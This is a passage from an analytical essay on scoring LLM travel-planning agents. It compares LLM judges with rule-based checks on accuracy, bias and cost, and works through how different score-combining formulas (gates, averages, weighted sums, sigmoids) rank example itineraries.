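A panel of language models chose the better trajectory in each pair, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that remained ambiguous. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed closely with each other, with kappa ranging from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for unsafe requests, but these figures don't measure their agreement with the panel. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore mostly measures a judge's agreement with other language models, and it would not reveal errors that the judge and the panel share.

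The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, where chance is again 50%. No model was good at everything. GPT-5 was right on 84.80% of the pairs about unsafe requests but only 45.82% of the pairs from the hardest planning conversations, where the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 60.21%. That last group has only 73 pairs, so a difference of a few points means little, but a 14-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

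Accuracy was fairly steady on inputs under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most for the pair-wise judges, perhaps because they read both trajectories at once, while a reward model scores one at a time.

I would not put too much weight on that collapse, though a benchmark designer should still take it as a warning.

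The collapse probably rests on few pairs, because the longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens and even the longest category averages about 6,500.

Counting turns of conversation gives a different picture:

| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models that score one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
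| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges did better on the longest conversations than on the shortest, so a long exchange is apparently not a problem in itself. A few enormous search results may be harder to judge than many short messages. A finished itinerary for a four-day trip should be well within the length that judges can score reliably.

The kinds of mistakes are more relevant to travel. Weaker judges often missed changes to the request. For example, if a traveller asked to keep Tuesday free for a meeting and then moved the meeting to Wednesday, a weaker judge might still reward a plan that kept Tuesday free. Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls and to give credit when the agent retried a failed search without changing anything.

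A judge with 70% accuracy can still improve results. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task, then had a judge, Qwen-Plus, pick one. The test's own evaluator scored the choice. Random picks scored 49.32, the judge's picks scored 55.14, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.47, so the judge achieved almost half of the possible improvement over random picks. This is better evidence that the judge's scores are valid than agreement with a panel, because the final score doesn't come from the panel.

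### Order, length and self-preference

Making more requests reduces random errors but not biases. The best-known bias is *position bias*, in which the verdict depends on which plan comes first. It seems to be fading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and found that it had almost disappeared from the newer ones. Judges that handle images as well as text may have improved less, since *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that their sensitivity to order still varied widely.

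The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison twice with the plans swapped. Wang and colleagues do this and average the results, so a judge that always picks the first option gets exactly 50%. Swapping stops position from favouring one planner overall, but it doesn't help a judge tell which plan is better. Qu and colleagues describe three runs at temperature 0 for their pair-wise judges but don't mention swapping, so position bias may have reduced those judges' accuracy somewhat.

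*Verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers regardless of content, has been more persistent. All five of the 2026 judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* had it, and the judges in *MM-JudgeBias* were more vulnerable to length than to order. The newer judges were also susceptible to emotional tone and appeals to authority.

This matters for travel plans because they contain sales talk. Qu and colleagues prompt the planner to include a short recommendation that makes users feel the itinerary suits them, and a judge given the whole answer will read it too. A simple precaution would be to remove the recommendation and any long descriptions before judging, leaving the places, times and prices. Matching the lengths of the two answers, as in Plan-RewardBench, works for building a test set but isn't possible when the planner's answers can be any length.

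*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. A judge may also favour the output of related models, which *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) calls "preference leakage". Self-preference is hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text simply because the text is better.

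In the expert study, GPT-5.4 wrote one of the plans in 82% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 79%. As pair-wise judges, these two models agreed with the experts least often, at 54.46% each, while the Claude and Gemini models, which had written none of the plans, reached 58% to 60%. Self-preference could explain this pattern, but so could the two models being weaker judges, and the differences are small for a sample of about 210 pairs. Counting how often each judge wrongly chose its own plan would help distinguish between these explanations.

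Designers can avoid the problem by choosing judges that aren't among the planners. Wang and colleagues used separate models to generate and label their trajectories. Hiding the planner's name also makes sense. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels on responses can bias a judge in either direction.

Averaging several judges, as Shen and colleagues do with two, helps only when the judges have different biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested whether rewriting answers in a more emotional tone would flip the verdict. The choice of text explained 90% of the variation in flips among the language-model judges. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others flipped almost none, so a larger panel would often have made the same mistake unanimously.

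## What do rules and judges cost?

Adding judges to a panel also multiplies the bill, because every judge has to read every plan. With rules, most of the expense comes before anyone scores the first plan. In both cases the cost of scoring $N$ plans is roughly

$$\text{cost}(N) = F + cN,$$

where $F$ is the cost of setting up the method and $c$ is the cost per plan. Rules have a high $F$ and a $c$ close to zero, and judges usually have the opposite.

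Suppose a programmer who charges $100 an hour takes two hours to write and test a rule that checks opening hours, while a judge prompt for the same task takes a few minutes to write and costs half a cent per call. The judge's calls add up to $200, the price of writing the rule, after 40,000 plans. On money alone, the judge is cheaper for a benchmark with a thousand requests, and the rule is cheaper for a training run that scores hundreds of thousands of plans. Both methods need the museum's opening hours, so the cost of getting that data doesn't affect the comparison.

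### Paying for rules

The data can easily cost more than the code. *TripScore* uses records of flights, hotels and attractions that professional operators maintain for Trip.com's service. Qu and colleagues froze a copy in August 2025, and their requests draw on 9,376 hotels and 10,997 attractions from it. A university team would have to collect or buy similar data. A live service would also need to keep its data up to date, or its checks would approve visits based on old opening hours.

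People also have to check the tasks. *TripScore* has 1,000 minimal test requests but only 219 free-form ones. Qu and colleagues kept the free-form set small partly because experts had to verify every request and privacy filtering was expensive.

They don't say what the verification cost, but *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a benchmark for medical chatbots, reports the cost of similar work. Its doctors received about 860,000 yen for 80 cases, or 11,000 yen per case. The plan allowed 30 minutes to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers, an hour in total. At that rate, 219 travel requests would take 219 hours, and expanding the set to 1,000 would take another 781 hours.

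Judges can also take a lot of work to set up, as in the medical benchmark, where the judge uses rubrics. A general prompt about variety works for any city, but when each request needs its own rubric, an expert has to write each one.

Writing the code for rules is getting easier. For VERIF, Peng and colleagues had a language model write Python checks for length, format and keywords, then read the scripts and found almost no errors. Travel rules are harder to write and reuse. To adapt the *ChinaTravel* solver to their own data, Qu and colleagues rebuilt its basic functions into a set of 32. They also removed the rules about restaurants, dishes, room types and the number of travellers, and added commonsense constraints. A judge might need only a few prompt changes to work on a new dataset.

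Once the rules are written, a developer can fix a mistake in them and rescore every old plan for almost nothing. But each change to a judge's prompt means paying for the calls again. In *JHealthBench-L*, superseded runs and re-grading took 17.4 of the main judge's 42.9 hours of computing time.

### The bill for one training run

Judge calls add up quickly during training. The *TripScore* training set has 3,493 requests, and the training algorithm generates eight plans for each, or 27,944 plans in one pass. Two of the quality measures, landmarks and variety, need a judge, so rating every plan on both would take 55,888 calls.

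Pairwise judging can take more calls. A group of $n$ plans has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so eight plans have 28 pairs, and judging every pair for every request would take 97,804 calls.

A sorting algorithm needs fewer comparisons because it can skip comparing A with C once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. The number grows on the order of $n \log n$. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 17 comparisons for eight plans, or 59,381 for the training set. The reduction is greater for larger groups. For example, 64 plans have 2,016 pairs, but merge sort needs at most 321 comparisons. However, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm compared.

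*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons further, to 14 for eight plans, by using a seeded knockout tournament. The planner writes one of the eight plans with its randomness turned off, and a judge compares each of the other seven with it to produce a provisional ranking. The judge then compares plans in a seven-match knockout that pairs the highest-ranked plan with the lowest.

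The price depends on how much the judge reads and writes. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for its Gemini 3.7 Flash model and $3.75 per million output tokens, including any hidden reasoning. The estimates below assume that:

- a plan has 3,500 tokens, half the maximum that Qu and colleagues allow in training;
- the instructions add 500 tokens for a rating, and the instructions and request add 1,000 for a comparison;
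- the judge's reply and reasoning together take 500 tokens.

A rating then costs

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 0.75 + 500 \times 3.75}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0049,$$

and a comparison, which includes two plans, costs $0.0079.

| Method | Calls per request | Calls for the training set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ratings per plan | 16 | 55,888 | $272 |
| Every pair | 28 | 97,804 | $770 |
| Merge sort | at most 17 | 59,381 | $468 |
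| Seeded knockout | 14 | 48,902 | $385 |
| Comparison with one reference plan | 7 | 24,451 | $193 |

To cancel position bias, each comparison can be run in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls for the last four methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do this, so their knockout takes as many calls as comparing every pair once.

If the judge reasons for 5,000 tokens instead of 500, the two ratings per plan cost $1,216 instead of $272. Google's rates for this model will double on January 1, 2027. Google offers a 50% discount for batch processing, but it is meant for work that can wait, and a training algorithm needs the scores before it can take its next step.

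Testing a finished planner is much cheaper. The planner writes one plan for each of the 1,219 test requests, and each plan gets at most two ratings, or three if the request is free-form. That comes to at most 2,657 ratings, which cost about $13.

At the same prices, having a language model convert a prose itinerary into structured data could cost more than having it rate the plan. If the structured version is as long as the original, the model has to write 3,500 tokens, each costing five times as much as a token it reads. The conversion would then cost 1.6 cents, over three times the price of a rating. Rules are therefore nearly free to run only if the planner writes structured data itself, as in *TripScore*.

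Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether methods that make fewer comparisons produce worse planners. They trained a travel planner with each method, then had two judges compare its plans with a fixed set of baseline plans. The planner won 32.9% of the time when training had compared every pair, 32.5% with the knockout, and 27.8% with the reference plan alone. This suggests that the knockout works almost as well as comparing every pair and that the reference plan works less well, but the test has only 250 requests, so even the five-point gap could be chance. The knockout did better than comparing every pair on two of the five types of task.

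### What researchers have paid

Published costs per judgment vary more than a hundredfold. The low end comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), in which three fast, inexpensive language models each made 5,003 judgments on texts such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. The costs work out to $0.37, $0.83 and $4.09 per 1,000 judgments. The fastest model finished in 14 minutes and the slowest in 105.

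*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, reports a total cost of $130.06 for 5,586 judgments on answers to 65 research questions, or about $23 per 1,000. The answers were probably much longer than those essays and replies. One of the two judges, Gemini-3-Flash, cost about a sixth as much as the other and ranked the three systems in the same order, but it gave higher scores. Nobody checked which judge's scores were right. The cheaper judge may be good enough for ranking planners, but if a developer requires a minimum score, the choice of judge could change the decision.

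Grading is most expensive when the judge reads a whole project. In *PaperBench* (2025), AI agents try to reproduce published research, and grading a single submission costs about $66 with o3-mini. The judge scores each rubric item separately, and each time it reads the paper, the full rubric and up to ten files from the submission. The researchers still found this much cheaper than hiring an expert. A version that grades only the code costs about $10, but it doesn't check whether running the code reproduces the results.

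For training, waiting time may matter more than price. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge for VERIF, and scoring a batch of 512 responses took about 180 seconds on eight H800 data-centre GPUs. This was roughly 80% of each training step, so the judge made training about five times slower. At that pace, the 55,888 ratings for *TripScore* would take five and a half hours. The judge in *JHealthBench-L* made about 4,000 judgments an hour on one GPU when responses were long, so it would need 14 hours for the same number.

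### Making judges cheaper

Asking several questions in a single call can save time. Instructions in VERIF's training data average 6.2 constraints, nearly five of which need a judge. Peng and colleagues put all the constraints that need a judge in one prompt, and the judge outputs only whether the response satisfies every one. A response that meets four out of five therefore gets the same score from the judge as one that meets none.

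The combined question is also harder to answer. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the trained model's score on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, dropped from 84.5% to 76.9%. They suspect that checking everything at once requires step-by-step reasoning. If so, batching the questions reduces the number of calls but makes it harder to save money by using a simpler judge.

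A judge can also read the whole rubric at once but give a separate verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this cost 18% to 45% less than asking about one criterion at a time. The saving is much smaller than the reduction in calls, presumably because the judge still reasons about and explains every verdict. Their conclusions about accuracy were the same with both methods, but other researchers recommend separate calls so that the judgment of one criterion doesn't influence the next.

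Peng and colleagues also trained a smaller judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, to reproduce QwQ-32B's verdicts, using about 130,000 examples that each contained an instruction, a response and a verdict. It scores a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time QwQ-32B needs. Collecting the verdicts takes about as much judging as scoring 250 batches, and one pass through the 22,000 training instructions takes almost 690 batches, so the small judge could save more GPU time within a single training run than it took to create.

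Using the small judge seems to lower accuracy somewhat. The model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, 4.5 points lower than with QwQ-32B. On SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions, it scored 49.5% instead of 54.7%. The results on FollowBench were almost equal. Using a 7-billion-parameter model without the special training as the judge gave only 77.1% on IFEval.

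An even cheaper option is a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one called Jev, which made all 5,003 judgments in 29 seconds for $0.063. It was significantly more accurate than the language-model judges in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four.

Jev can also be the first stage of a *cascade*, which sends only uncertain cases to a language model, much as a judge can be used when a rule is inconclusive. On seven of the nine test sets, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost.

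The risk of a cascade is that the language models don't review the classifier's confident mistakes. But on the seven test sets with graded scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so sending them those cases would rarely have helped. Cascades therefore save money with little effect on accuracy. None of the test sets contained travel plans, and the longest text on the graded scales had 1,114 words, so results might differ for long itineraries.

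Some researchers save money by running the judge only once. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, did this after three runs with GPT-4.1 gave overall results within 0.2% of each other. Using a single run probably changes the overall results little if other judges are as consistent as GPT-4.1.

Developers can also reduce waiting time without making fewer calls. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that simulate the software environments AI agents work in, uses *asynchronous* judging in training. The program sends requests without waiting for earlier replies and spreads them over several machines. If each reply took 10 seconds, 512 calls would take 85 minutes one after another but only 80 seconds with 64 running at once.

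Asynchronous judging uses the same number of tokens and shouldn't make the verdicts less accurate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report how much time this saved. The developer still has to decide what happens when a judge call fails. In this system, a valid judge score gives a reward between 5 and 25, but an unusable reply counts as 0, so a technical fault can give a good response a lower reward than the worst verdict would.

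For travel plans, running the rules first also saves judge calls, because the judge can skip plans that fail the feasibility gate without changing any scores. For Qwen3-14B's form-like plans, this would eliminate almost two-thirds of the calls before training, but only a fifth afterwards.

Speed was another reason Qu and colleagues left the judge out of training. Waiting for its ratings could have added hours, though price was probably not an obstacle, since the ratings would have cost only a few hundred dollars. Their planners' full scores, which include the judge's ratings, still improved. But without a judge, the training reward can't reflect how dull Plan A is.

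## How are the separate scores combined into one number?

A developer who uses a language-model judge needs a formula to combine its ratings with the results of the rules. The choice of formula can change which of two plans gets the higher reward, even when their separate scores stay the same.

Suppose a benchmark runs ten required checks on Plans A and B, scores their soft qualities with rules, and has a judge rate their appeal. All three results range from 0 to 1.

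| | Share of checks passed ($c$) | Soft rules ($s$) | Judge ($j$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Plan B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Plan B's only failure is visiting the museum on a Monday, when it is closed. Some of the formulas below use a single quality score, $q$, which is the average of $s$ and $j$. It is 0.425 for A and 0.95 for B.

### All or nothing

The strictest formula gives a plan 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise:

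$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{the plan passes check } i]$$

Plan A scores 1 and Plan B scores 0. The final pass rate in *TravelPlanner* is the average of this score over all plans.

The formula treats every violation as fatal and ignores everything else. Treating every violation as fatal is reasonable if a program will book the trip exactly as written, but ignoring everything else is much harder to defend. Plan A would still score 1 if it included the castle and the harbour, so a developer couldn't use the score to tell the dull version from the good one.

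### Averages and weighted sums

The plain average is at the other extreme:

$$S = \frac{c + s + j}{3}$$

Plan A scores 0.62 and Plan B scores 0.93. Because the average counts a point the same on every scale, a high score on one scale can fully offset a low score on another. Plan B would still be ahead, by 0.63 to 0.62, if it failed all ten checks.

A weighted sum lets the designer make the checks count for more:

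$$S = w c + (1 - w) q$$

Plan A overtakes Plan B only if $w$ is more than 0.84, and this threshold depends on the number of checks. If the benchmark ran 100 checks and Plan B failed one, $w$ would have to be more than 0.98. To guarantee that a plan with a failed check never beats a plan without one, whatever their quality, the designer needs

$$w > \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of checks. That is 91% for ten checks and 99% for a hundred. Gerevini and Long found weighted sums in PDDL3 awkward for the same reason.

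Averages of averages also contain weights, which are easy to overlook. In *Trip+*, each soft rule gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. For a user who wants a relaxed trip, a plan scores 1 if it averages up to three attractions a day, 0.5 if it averages more than three and up to four, and 0 if it averages more than four. The benchmark averages the scores for the rules that apply within each dimension, such as comfort or transport, and then averages the dimensions.

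Suppose five rules apply to comfort, one to transport and one to the budget. Failing a comfort rule then lowers the score by a fifth of a third, or 0.07. If the user prefers trains and the plan has none, the score drops by a full third, because the train rule is the only one in its dimension. The train rule counts five times as much as the rest-break or early-start rule only because of how the designers grouped the rules.

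*Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation for Real-World LLM Planning with Multifaceted Constraints* (2025) states its weights openly. A simulated traveller goes through the plan and rates the whole trip ($T$), each day ($D_i$) and the attractions on each day ($P_i$). For a trip of $N$ days, the score is

$$S = 0.6\,T + 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (0.6\,D_i + 0.4\,P_i).$$

If the museum is Plan B's only attraction on Monday and the traveller rates both the museum and the day zero, those two ratings lower the plan's score by at most 10 points out of 100. The plan loses more only if the museum's closure also lowers the traveller's rating of the whole trip.

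### Two rankings of the same planners

*DeepPlanning* reports both an average and an all-or-nothing score for every planner, so it shows how much the choice matters in practice. If a plan passes $d$ of Zhang and colleagues' eight groups of commonsense checks, and $u$ is 1 when it meets all of the user's requirements and 0 when it misses any, its *composite score* is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{8} + u\right).$$

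Its *case accuracy* is 1 if $d = 8$ and $u = 1$, and 0 otherwise.

Plan B fails the business-hours group, so its composite is 0.94 and its case accuracy is 0. Plan A scores 1 on both. This benchmark has no judge, so Plan B's appeal can't offset its museum error.

A high commonsense score can still offset a low score on the user's requirements, and vice versa. A failed commonsense group lowers the combined score by 0.0625, but a single missed requirement lowers it by 0.5. Booking a hotel without the washing machine the user asked for therefore lowers the score eight times as much as planning a visit to a closed museum.

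The table compares the two scores for four planners, all with their reasoning modes on. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| Planner | Composite score | Fully correct plans | Fully correct if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7% | 11% |
| o3 | 66.1 | 11.3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8 | 13.8% | 2% |

GPT-5.2's composite of 85.8 looks like a good mark for a planner that gets almost two-thirds of its plans wrong. But each plan has nine chances to fail: the eight commonsense groups and the user's requirements. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups on average and met all the requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If it passed every group at the same rate, and the failures had nothing to do with each other, the share of fully correct plans would be

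$$0.885^8 \times 0.833 = 0.31.$$

Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign that planners struggle to combine individually correct steps into a coherent plan. They may be right, and their study of individual errors supports this, but the gap itself is weak evidence because unrelated errors would produce a slightly larger gap.

The other three planners beat the independent prediction by more, so their failures must cluster, with some plans failing several groups and others failing none. One likely reason is that some tasks are easier than others. (If the eight groups have different pass rates, the independent prediction is lower still, so the clustering is stronger than the table suggests.)

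o3 passes more of the commonsense groups than Qwen3-Max, 76.5% against 64.0%, but its failures are spread over more plans, so fewer of its plans are fully correct. Someone who wants a draft to correct by hand might choose o3, while someone who wants plans to book automatically might choose Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max's lead in fully correct plans isn't certain, because it is about 24 out of 960, and those plans cover only 120 tasks, each in two languages and run four times.

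The benchmark's overall ranking uses a further average, taken across travel and shopping. Gemini-3-Flash gets 28.8% and Qwen3-Max 28.7%, although Gemini-3-Flash produces less than half as many correct travel plans (5.9% against 13.8%). Its higher shopping score makes up the difference.

### Multiplying by a gate

A benchmark can also multiply quality by a gate $G$, which is 1 if the plan passes all the required checks and 0 if it doesn't:

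$$S = G \cdot q$$

Plan A scores 0.425 and Plan B scores 0. Unlike the all-or-nothing score, the product distinguishes between feasible plans. Its flaw is that a feasible plan with a quality score of 0 gets the same result as an impossible one.

The result also depends on which checks the gate contains. Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, built a benchmark in which a planner has to infer users' preferences from what they clicked, saved and booked in the past. The reward for training their planner is

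$$R = P + F \cdot (C + U),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the itinerary has the correct format and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the score for commonsense constraints and $U$ is the score for the user's preferences. $P$ is −1 if any call to a search tool or to the planner's memory returned an error, and 0 otherwise.

This gate checks only the format, and Plan B passes it because it is well formed. If $C$ is the share of checks passed and $U$ is the quality score from the example, Plan B earns 1.85 and Plan A earns 1.43. A developer who hears that a reward is "gated" therefore still needs to find out what the gate checks.

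The penalty $P$ is outside the product, so a readable itinerary can earn less than an unreadable one. If $C$ and $U$ run from 0 to 1, a readable itinerary with $C = 0.5$ and $U = 0.3$ earns −0.2 after one failed search, while an unreadable itinerary earns 0 if every search worked.

Shao and colleagues put a gate inside a pass rate. To keep planners from profiting from false prices, their *conditional logical pass rate* gives credit for a user's requirements only if the plan also satisfies every environmental constraint:

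$$\text{C-LPR} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes all environmental checks}] \cdot \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ passes } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

Here $P$ is the set of plans and $C_p$ contains the user's requirements for plan $p$. The four invented plans from the earlier example met 7 of their 8 user-stated requirements, a micro rate of 88%. Only Plans 1 and 2 passed all the commonsense checks, and together they met 3 requirements, so the conditional rate is 3/8, or 38%.

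The word "conditional" is a little misleading. A true conditional rate would include only the 4 requirements of the plans that passed the gate, which gives 75%. Shao and colleagues keep the requirements of the failed plans in the denominator, so a planner can't get a high score from a few valid plans.

The gate changes the ranking in *ChinaTravel*. On easy requests, one GPT-4o planner met 89.4% of the individual requirements, but its conditional rate was 0 because none of its plans passed all the environmental checks. Shao and colleagues' own system, using DeepSeek-V3, scored 70.4% on both measures.

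### The staged gate in TripScore

Qu and colleagues use fixed penalties and bonuses to separate feasible plans from infeasible ones. A plan's reward is

$$R = F + C + w_3 Q + w_4 U,$$

where $Q$ is a weighted average of the seven general quality measures and $U$ is a weighted average of the scores for the user's preferences. Both averages lie between 0 and 1. $F$ and $C$ are points for format and common sense, and depend on how far the plan gets:

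| Result | $F$ | $C$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a format check | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Passes format, fails a commonsense check | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Passes both | 1 | 1 | 2 plus quality |

For form-like requests, the weights that Qu and colleagues fitted to the experts' choices are $w_3 = 1.0$ and $w_4 = 0.1$, so a feasible plan scores between 2 and $2 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 3.1$. For free-form requests, $w_4$ is 1.4, so the maximum is $2 + 1.0 + 1.4 = 4.4$. An infeasible plan scores at most 0, which is at least 2 points below any feasible plan.

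That guarantee holds only if the program withholds the quality terms from infeasible plans, as Qu and colleagues intend. The formula alone doesn't do this. If the program added those terms to every plan, a plan that failed a commonsense check could reach 1.1 on a form-like request, which is still below 2. On a free-form request, it could reach 2.4 and outscore a weak feasible plan.

The request for Plans A and B is free-form because the traveller wrote "Leave Tuesday free for my meeting". If we simplify by using the soft score as $s$ and the preference score as $j$, Plan A gets $2 + 0.6 + 1.4 \times 0.25 = 2.95$ and Plan B gets 0.

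Compensation returns when Qu and colleagues average the scores over many requests. Suppose one planner's form-like plans are perfect except that a share $f$ of them fail the format checks, while another planner's plans are always feasible but have no quality at all. They tie when

$$3.1(1 - f) - 3f = 2,$$

which gives $f = 0.18$. With fewer failures than that, the first planner has the higher average, although its failed plans lose to the other planner's every time.

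The average can also be hard to interpret because it mixes the quality of feasible plans with how often plans pass the gate. On form-like requests, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.69 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 1.26. Based on the published pass rates, feasible plans averaged about 2.94 for GPT-5.4 and 2.88 for DeepSeek. Quality explains only about 0.05 of the 0.43-point gap, and the rest comes from how often each model's plans failed the gate.

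This calculation seems to work for the stronger models. For Qwen3-8B, however, it gives 3.4, which is above the maximum of 3.1, so at least one of that model's published figures must be wrong or measured differently.

### A smooth gate

A strict gate treats nine passed checks out of ten the same as none. A smooth gate instead gives more credit for quality as the plan passes more checks. TourPlanner, a travel-planning system from 2026, uses a sigmoid for this purpose in training. This is the S-shaped function $\sigma$ from *TripTailor*'s reward model, which rises from 0 to 1. A simple version of the idea is

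$$S = c + \sigma\big(k(c - \tau)\big) \cdot q.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the share of checks at which half the quality counts, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The constants here are invented, not TourPlanner's. With $\tau = 0.95$, the results for the two plans are:

| Steepness ($k$) | Share of quality counted, A | Share of quality counted, B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 1.24 | 1.32 |
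| 10 | 62% | 38% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 1.31 | 1.16 |

Plan B wins if the curve is shallow and Plan A wins if it is steep, with a near tie at $k = 10$. A smooth gate therefore limits compensation without ruling it out, and how much it allows depends on $k$, which few leaderboard readers will look up. It also depends on the number of checks. With 100 checks and one failure, $c$ is 0.99, and a curve steep enough for ten checks would barely lower the score.

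Even a perfectly feasible plan doesn't receive its full quality score in this version. Plan A gets 73% of its quality score at the steepest setting in the table. A designer could fix this by dividing the sigmoid by its value at $c = 1$.

### Adding and deducting points

In *GroupTravelBench*, where one trip has to suit several people, Cheng and colleagues give points for each preference. Satisfying a strong preference earns 2 points and violating it loses 2. A weak preference is worth 1 point either way. If traveller $i$ ends up with $u_i$ points, the group's score is

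$$\text{utility} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N - d}{N}$$

for a group of $N$ people, where $d$ is a deduction for splitting up. Each split into $K$ subgroups adds $K - 1$ to $d$.

Suppose two of four friends insist on the castle, the other two insist on the harbour, and there is time for only one. If they all go to the castle, the points cancel out and the utility is 0. If they split up, each person gets 2 points, the group loses 1 point as a penalty for splitting, and the utility is $(8 - 1)/4 = 1.75$. The penalty is small compared with the points for strong preferences, so splitting up is usually worthwhile when those preferences clash.

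Points are easy to explain and can record harm as well as benefit, but the total has no natural maximum. A task with more preferences offers more points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's utility rose from 9.46 on easy tasks to 10.36 on hard ones, even though the average of its other scores fell from 62.2 to 48.1. Converting utility to a percentage would require knowing the best possible plan for each group, and Cheng and colleagues say there are too many possible itineraries to find the best one. They therefore report utility separately and don't calculate an overall average.

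A second formula measures fairness as the lowest individual score divided by the highest. If two travellers get 5 and 10 points, the plan is 50% fair. If they get 1 point each, it is 100% fair although both are worse off, so the fairness score is useful only alongside utility.

Neither measure requires a feasible plan. Only 8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's itineraries passed all nine validity checks, so almost all of its leading utility score must come from plans that failed at least one. The table in the paper does average the four measures other than utility, and the result shows compensation at work:

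| Planner | Preferences discovered | Fairness | Valid plans | Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0 | 48.1 | 1.0 | 85.2 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.0 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 62.2 | 37.3 |

Only one in a hundred of GPT-5.1's plans is valid, but it still comes out ahead, mainly because the judge gave its conversations high scores. Averaging therefore lets a pleasant conversation make up for an unusable itinerary, even though the rules and the judge score different things.

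### Should one failure cancel everything else?

The next table shows the scores for Plans A and B and for a third plan, which is Plan B with only the museum visit moved, to Wednesday. The third plan passes all ten checks. Each formula has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. For the points, the traveller has a strong preference for a free Tuesday and the castle, and a weak preference for the concert and the boat trip.

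| Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Weighted sum, 90% on checks | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| Quality times a strict gate | 0.43 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Staged gate, as in *TripScore* | 2.95 | 0 | 4.30 |
| Smooth gate, $k = 20$ | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| Points for preferences | −2 | 6 | 6 |

The corrected plan scores highest of the three, or ties for highest, in every row, but the rows differ in how much the correction adds. Under the plain average, it adds only 0.03, while one more step on the judge's five-point scale adds 0.08. A planner would therefore gain more from a slightly higher rating from the judge than from sending the traveller to a museum that is open. Under the staged gate, the correction adds 4.3 points.

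A strict gate also limits the damage from a bad judge. The judge's errors can still put feasible plans in the wrong order, but they can't rank an infeasible plan above a feasible one. With a plain average, overrating a plan by one step offsets two and a half failed checks.

The cost of a strict gate is that it discards information about near misses. Under the product, Plan B gets the same score as a plan that fails all ten checks, although Plan B needs one swap and the other plan needs rewriting. This makes weak planners impossible to rank. In *DeepPlanning*, ByteDance's Seed-1.8 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, both with reasoning on, have composite scores of 50.1 and 28.9, but neither produced a single fully correct travel plan. A developer choosing between them, or trying to improve one, learns nothing from two zeros. (The same loss of information affects training, where identical scores give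 the algorithm nothing to learn from.)

Strict gates also amplify mistakes in the checks. Suppose each check wrongly rejects a good plan with probability $e$, independently of the others. A good plan then passes all $n$ checks with probability

$$(1 - e)^n.$$

If each of the 21 commonsense checkpoints in *DeepPlanning* had a 1% error rate, 19% of perfect plans would fail overall, but their average share of checks passed would fall by only 1%. In *TripScore*, some of these mistakes cause especially large losses in score. If the program wrongly rejects a perfect free-form plan for its format, the score drops 7.4 points, from 4.4 to −3, while differences in quality can change the score by at most 2.4 points.

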